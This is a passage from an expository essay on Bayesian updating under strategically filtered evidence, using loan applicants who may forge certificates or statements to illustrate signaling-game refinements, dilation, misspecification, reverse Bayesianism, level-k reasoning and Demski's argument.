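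These theorems assume debaters who foresee every later move, and Sornwanee did not test them on real systems or judges. The odd-even pattern also depends on the judge adding up pieces of evidence that the debaters could have found for either answer. A judge who understood this, and who knew whether true evidence tends to be stronger or weaker, could ignore the number of pieces and compare one from each side.

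## What Bayes' rule leaves undetermined

An evaluator who remembers to account for missing evidence and makes no arithmetic errors may still be unable to say how likely an applicant is to repay. Bayes' rule turns likelihoods into a posterior, but the evaluator has to get the likelihoods from somewhere else.

Without known likelihoods, Bayes' rule forbids very little. Suppose a lender starts at 0.80, moves to 0.95 when an applicant shows savings and drops to 0.10 when one doesn't. That is correct if 98 percent of good applicants and 21 percent of bad ones show savings. A lender who moves only to 0.81 and 0.79 is also correct if the shares are 51 and 48 percent. More generally, Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2026) prove in *Inertial Updating with General Information* that when nobody knows how information arises, almost any way of updating counts as Bayes' rule for some choice of likelihoods.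 The only condition is that learning an event has happened must lower the probability of everything outside the event and of nothing inside it. In the savings example, the rule does exclude a lender whose estimate rises whatever the applicant shows, because the two posteriors must average out to the prior.

### Evidence that nobody was expected to send

Suppose loan applicants can attach an accountant's certificate of their savings. A genuine certificate costs a good applicant $300, a convincing forgery would cost a bad applicant $2,500, and approval is worth $2,000 to either applicant. The lender approves only applicants whose probability of being good is above 0.90. Its prior is 0.80, so it refuses everyone who sends nothing. It also believes that any certificate must be a forgery, and refuses anyone who sends one. Good applicants know this and don't buy certificates. Since nobody sends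 one, the lender never sees a case that would prove its belief wrong.

This lender doesn't violate Bayes' rule. The probability of a certificate is zero for both types, so the likelihood ratio is 0/0. Game theorists call such evidence *off the equilibrium path*. Wolitzky (2024), in *Signaling Games*, notes that games of this kind often have many equilibria because Bayes' rule doesn't determine what to believe after such evidence. Kreps and Sobel (1994), in *Signalling*, describe a receiver who "threatens with beliefs", holding the worst possible opinion of anyone who sends something unexpected. Here that belief costs 800 good applicants $1,700 each and the lender $800,000 in profit.

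Cho and Kreps (1987), in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria*, proposed restrictions on what a receiver may believe in this position. The best known is the *intuitive criterion*. Write u*(t) for what type t gets in the equilibrium and u(t, s, a) for what it would get by sending s and receiving the response a. After an unexpected s, the receiver should rule out every type for which

$$\max_a u(t,s,a)<u^*(t)$$

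where a ranges over the responses that would make sense under some belief. If one of the remaining types would then be sure to gain by sending s, the equilibrium fails.

A bad applicant who forges a certificate ends up $500 worse off than if they had sent nothing, even if the lender believes it. A good applicant could gain $1,700 by sending one. The lender should therefore conclude that a certificate comes from a good applicant and approve the loan. Good applicants will then send certificates, so the equilibrium in which nobody sends one breaks down.

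If a forgery costs $1,500, though, a bad applicant could gain $500 by fooling the lender. The criterion then rules out nobody, and the lender may go on treating every certificate as fake. Kreps and Sobel point out that the criterion has no force when messages cost nothing.

A stricter test, D1, compares the lowest chance of approval at which each type of applicant would send a certificate. If a forgery costs $1,500, a bad applicant needs at least a 75 percent chance of approval to make it worthwhile, while a good applicant will send a certificate for anything above 15 percent. Under D1, the lender therefore attributes an unexpected certificate to a good applicant. But if the lender approved every certificate, all the bad applicants would forge one and the posterior would return to 0.80. Behaviour settles only when about 44 percent of bad applicants forge and the lender approves three quarters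 of the certificates, each of which is genuine with probability 0.90. The lender abandons the old equilibrium because it is certain that the first certificate is genuine, even though a tenth of certificates are forged in the new equilibrium.

The economist Joseph Stiglitz raised an objection of this kind to the intuitive criterion. *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (Zeng, 2025) illustrates it with workers who are worth either 1 or 2 to an employer and can buy education that teaches them nothing. Each unit of education costs the weaker workers 1 and the stronger workers 0.5. If 10 percent of workers are weak and nobody buys education, everyone earns the average, 1.90.

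Suppose a worker now arrives with 0.15 units of education. A weak worker could get at most 2 − 0.15 = 1.85 with that much education, less than the 1.90 available without it, while an able one could get 1.925. By the intuitive criterion the employer must conclude that the worker is able, so the equilibrium without education fails. But if all able workers buy 0.15 units for this reason, the employer will take anyone without education to be weak and pay them 1. Weak workers will then also buy 0.15 units, because 1.85 is more than 1. Education of 0.15 now indicates only an average worker, so an able worker who buys it nets 1.825, less than the 1.90 they got when nobody bought education.

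The criterion leaves only the outcome in which able workers buy a full unit and end up with 1.5, while weak workers end up with 1. Everyone is worse off than at 1.90. The same happens even if only one worker in a million is weak. Kreps and Sobel call this perhaps the least appealing feature of such results. Cho and Kreps knew of the difficulty, and Zeng quotes their remark that the criterion "is not completely intuitive".

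Mailath, Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite argued in *Belief-based refinements in signalling games* (1993) that the logical foundations of such tests are problematic. In their alternative, *undefeated equilibrium*, the receiver interprets an unexpected message, where possible, as an attempt to move to another whole equilibrium that the sender prefers. Zeng's own test also compares whole equilibria. With two types of worker, it selects the outcome without education if at most half of the workers are weak, and the one with a full unit of education otherwise.

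With three types of worker, Zeng's reasoning resembles the unraveling of silence. Suppose workers are worth 1, 2 or 3, with shares of 35, 20 and 45 percent. If no one buys education, everyone gets 2.10. The best workers would get slightly more, 2.13, in an equilibrium where they and the middle group each buy 1.1 units of education. The middle group would get only 1.85 in that equilibrium, so it would prefer that no one bought education. But once the best workers buy it, the employer values the remaining workers at 1.36 on average, so the middle group does better by buying it too.

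These tests also predict how people will choose. Schmidt and Buell (2014), in *Decision Making Under Information Asymmetry*, ran an experiment about a firm that knows more than an outside investor. The intuitive criterion predicted choices poorly, and the undefeated test predicted them better.

A lender may be able to avoid choosing between tests by ensuring that no evidence has probability zero. Wolitzky describes models in which the receiver observes signals with some noise, and others in which people try out unusual signals while still learning how the game works. Suppose 5 percent of good applicants and 0.1 percent of bad applicants already have a certificate because a landlord asked for one. If they attach it without thinking, the likelihood ratio is 50 and the posterior is above 0.99. The lender could also approve a few certificate holders as a trial and see who repays. The trial has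 to be too small to attract forgers, because otherwise the lender is measuring the response to a new rule.

Wolitzky's lecture covers another approach, in which the receiver has to pay a little to look at the signal. A receiver won't pay to look for a signal that nobody sends, so it can't punish people for sending it. That rules out some implausible equilibria, but not this one, because a lender that never opens certificates refuses everyone, just like a lender that thinks they are all forged.

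### When the faking rate could be anything

Bank statements are a different case, because the lender sees them every day. What it may not know is how many are forged. In the savings example, let r be the share of the 140 bad applicants without savings who forge a statement. Then

$$P(\text{good}\mid\text{savings shown})=\frac{720}{780+140r},\qquad P(\text{good}\mid\text{none shown})=\frac{80}{80+140(1-r)}$$

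A lender that knows nothing about r and refuses to guess has a range of posteriors instead of one. The range is 0.78 to 0.92 for an applicant who shows savings and 0.36 to 1 for one who doesn't. Before opening the file, the lender's probability was exactly 0.80. Both ranges contain 0.80, so the lender knows in advance that opening the file will make its estimate less precise.

Statisticians call this *dilation*. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out that it conflicts with the familiar Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a decision. Dilation occurs here because savings count in an applicant's favor when r is below 6/7 and against the applicant when r is above it, and the lender can't tell which applies. If the lender could establish that r is at most 1/2, the ranges would be 0.85 to 0.92 with savings and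 0.36 to 0.53 without, and the statement would be useful again.

If r stays constant while the lender learns it, more data can also narrow the range, because the share of applicants who show savings depends on r. But *Divisive conditioning* (1997) shows that in certain models with a set of priors, dilation remains even as the data grow without limit.

The standard Bayesian reply is to put a prior on r, as the lender did with its forecasts of forgers' costs. If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the posterior for an applicant with savings is 0.85. But the posterior depends on which quantity is given an even prior. Suppose the lender knows only that forgery costs are spread evenly between $0 and some maximum, that this maximum is between $2,000 and $10,000, and that people forge when it costs them less than $2,000. The rate is then between 20 and 100 percent. If the lender treats all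 those rates as equally likely, the average rate is 60 percent and the posterior is 0.83. If it treats all the maximum costs as equally likely, the average rate is 40 percent and the posterior is 0.86. A lender that needs 0.85 would refuse the applicant under the first prior and approve them under the second, with the same information.

Another reply is to decide by the worst case. Suppose a good loan earns $1,000 and a bad one loses $3,000. The lender then needs a probability of at least 0.75 that the loan is good to break even.

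| Policy | Profit if nobody forges | If half forge | If all forge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lend to everyone, without looking | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Lend only to those who show savings | $540,000 | $330,000 | $120,000 |

A worst-case lender that decides after reading the files follows the second policy. It approves applicants with savings, whose probability of repaying is at least 0.78, and refuses the rest, whose probability could be as low as 0.36. If the same lender had to choose a policy before reading the files, it would choose the first, because that policy's worst outcome is $80,000 better. It should therefore be willing to pay up to $80,000 not to see the statements, or else commit in advance to ignoring them.

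The lender that declines to update and stays at 0.80 avoids this inconsistency but gives up $340,000 if nobody forges. Lending only to those with savings is the better policy whenever fewer than 81 percent forge, so the lender only needs to judge whether the rate is above or below 81 percent, which is much easier than choosing an exact prior. Refusing to update makes sense when the break-even point is in the middle of the range of forgery rates the lender considers possible and an audit would cost too much.

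Dominiak and colleagues propose a way to update without likelihoods. They treat information as a constraint on probabilities, and the decision maker adopts the nearest belief that satisfies it. Suppose an opaque fraud detector outputs a 40 percent chance that a particular statement is a forgery. The lender had assumed that half of the 140 forge, so it thought that of every 850 such files, 720 came from good applicants, 60 from bad applicants with real savings and 70 from forgers. It raises the probability of forgery to 0.40 and keeps the other two groups in their old ratio of 12 to 1. The probability that the applicant is good falls from 0.85 to 0.6 × 12/13, or 0.55.

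For a report of this kind, all the distance measures classed as Bayesian give the same answer. For vaguer statements, such as "forgery is at least twice as likely as honest default", two people with the same prior can use different Bayesian measures and disagree. In an experiment on AI recommendations, people kept their prior when the advice agreed with it and moved substantially when it didn't, much as the theory predicts.

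The basic method assumes that the source is truthful. A weighted version moves only part of the way toward what the source reports, but the weight has to come from outside the method. This may be adequate for a fraud detector that has no stake in the loan, but not for the applicant's own statement, where we need to work out how far to believe the applicant.

### Tricks the evaluator has not thought of

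A prior over r covers every rate of forgery but no other kind of fraud. Suppose a gang submits 500 invented applicants alongside the usual 1,000, each with a perfect bank statement, and intends to repay none of the loans. Of the 1,500 files, 1,280 now show savings, or 85 percent. A lender that considers only forged statements, and is sure that 80 percent of applicants are good, finds that a faking rate of 52 percent fully explains this figure. It concludes that an applicant with savings has a 0.84 probability of repaying. The true probability is 720 out of 1,280, or 0.56.

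More files of the same kind make the lender more confident in the wrong answer. After 150,000 files, it would think it knew the faking rate to within about 1.3 percentage points. Statisticians call such a model *misspecified* because the truth is not among its hypotheses. Bayes' rule only moves probability among the hypotheses on the list.

Repayment records would reveal the error, but updating on them would not correct it. If the lender makes loans to everyone with savings and sees 56 percent of them repay, updating by Bayes' rule moves its estimate of the faking rate to 100 percent. Even at that rate, the lender still expects 78 percent to repay, and it expects 92 percent of files to show savings when only 85 percent do. Besides applying Bayes' rule, the lender has to check its model, notice that its best hypothesis fits badly, and look for a new one.

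Once somebody thinks of invented applicants, the lender has to make room for them. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø developed a theory of growing awareness for this situation, known as *reverse Bayesianism*. The new possibility takes some probability from the old ones, and the old ones keep their proportions to each other. If the lender gives invented applicants a probability δ and otherwise goes back to its honest figures, its estimate for someone with savings is

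$$\frac{0.72(1-\delta)}{0.78(1-\delta)+\delta}$$

This is 0.86 if δ is 5 percent and 0.70 if δ is 20 percent. The theory determines how the old probabilities should shrink for a given δ, but it doesn't determine δ, and the lending decision depends on δ. A lender with a cutoff of 0.90 should stop lending on the basis of savings once δ passes 2 percent.

Karni and Vierø later extended the theory to people who expect to discover something they can't yet describe. A lender can likewise reserve, say, 3 percent probability for "some other trick". But it can't calculate how likely a given file would be under a trick it hasn't imagined, so the reserve is more useful for deciding how much to lend in total, or how many files to audit, than for scoring any one applicant.

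### Each side modelling the other

Even when both sides know every way to game the score, the lender has to predict applicants who are trying to predict the lender. In the earlier example with a cutoff of 0.90, a lender that expects forgery refuses to lend, so applicants who expect refusal don't forge. But if the lender expects no forgery, it lends, which gives applicants a reason to forge again, and the reasoning repeats without end.

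| What bad applicants expect of the lender | Forgers | Probability of "good" with savings |
|---|---|---|
| It approves every statement | 70 | 0.85 |
| It refuses every statement | 0 | 0.92 |
| It approves 29 percent at random | 20 | 0.90 |

The last row is the equilibrium, which stops the regress by assuming that both sides are right about each other. Applicants must expect an approval rate of 29 percent, although the lender is indifferent at 0.90 and so has no reason to choose that rate over any other. The lender must know the applicants' costs and gains, and the applicants must know that it does. Wolitzky adds that in the standard definition, people who send unexpected evidence also know what the receiver would believe on seeing it. Dominiak and colleagues cite Compte and Postlewaite's argument that assuming people know how their data arise is as demanding as assuming common knowledge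 in a game.

*Level-k* models stop the regress by limiting how many steps ahead people reason. A level-0 player follows a simple habit, such as trusting statements. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on. With a trusting lender as level 0, level-1 applicants produce the first row of the table and level-3 applicants the second. The limit fits the finding that people rarely reason more than two steps ahead, but the evaluator must guess both the starting habit and the mix of levels. It must also assume that it reasons exactly one step further than everyone else, which can't be true of every player if the applicants all assume the same about themselves.

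The lender can combine these models without deciding which is right. Suppose some bad applicants expect every statement to succeed and the others expect every statement to fail. Lending on savings is profitable only if fewer than 29 percent of the bad applicants are in the first group. The lender might learn more about this share from a few interviews with caught forgers than from further reasoning.

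The best defence of equilibrium is that people reach it by trial and error, without thinking through the regress. That is plausible for a stable population of applicants who hear how others fared, but less plausible for a new product or a lender whose retraining swings back and forth. An evaluator that can commit to a published rule needs neither theory of the regress, because applicants only have to read the rule and the evaluator only has to predict one response to it.

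### Demski's argument

In the cases so far, the lender lacked some fact about the applicants. In his essay on filtered evidence, Abram Demski argues that a listener can have trouble even when the speaker is honest and simple enough to predict. The standard advice is to update on "the speaker said X" instead of on X itself. Demski considers a listener who follows this advice and meets three conditions.

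- The listener gives some probability to every list of statements that a computer program could generate.
- The listener is sure that the speaker is honest, so the probability of X, given that the speaker says X, is 1.
- The probabilities of a statement and its negation never add up to more than 1.

The conclusion is that no computer program could work out this listener's beliefs.

The listener considers it possible that the speaker is a program that lists all the theorems of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Suppose the statements so far fit this pattern and the listener becomes 60 percent confident in it. For any theorem T that the speaker hasn't mentioned yet, the listener is then at least 60 percent sure that the speaker will eventually state it. The listener is also certain that whatever the speaker says is true, so the listener must give T a probability of at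 least 0.60, even if its shortest proof runs to a million pages. If the axioms refute a statement, its negation is a theorem, so the statement can have a probability of at most 0.40. A program that could compute these probabilities could therefore separate provable statements from refutable ones by checking whether each probability is above or below one half. Logicians have proved that no program can do this for all statements, so no program can compute the listener's beliefs.

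In the comments, one reader asked why the listener couldn't be mistaken about T. Demski answered that this would break the honesty condition, because a Bayesian who holds a hypothesis holds all its consequences at once, without needing time to work them out. The reader then argued that honesty and filtering had little to do with the problem, and that it came from requiring the listener to reason now about everything the speaker will ever say, which would also be impossible with a liar. Another participant replied that the contradiction comes from combining the conditions, not from either one alone. Demski maintained that the result is a problem for the Bayesian treatment of filtered evidence, but accepted that as research it would be better presented as a limit on priors over mathematical statements.

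The sceptical reader seems to be right about filtering in the ordinary sense, because the speaker in the proof eventually states every theorem and the argument never uses an omission. But the argument does connect what someone will say with what is true, as every account of selected evidence does. Dominiak and colleagues cite a result by Liu (2026) that is closer to a lender's situation. Under that result, even someone who understands how signals arise may find it computationally intractable to extract the likelihoods that Bayes' rule needs.

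A lender can avoid Demski's theorem by dropping the first condition and considering only a short list of ways applicants might choose their evidence. Every practical scoring model is limited in this way. The calculation then becomes possible, but the lender is again exposed to any trick not on the list.
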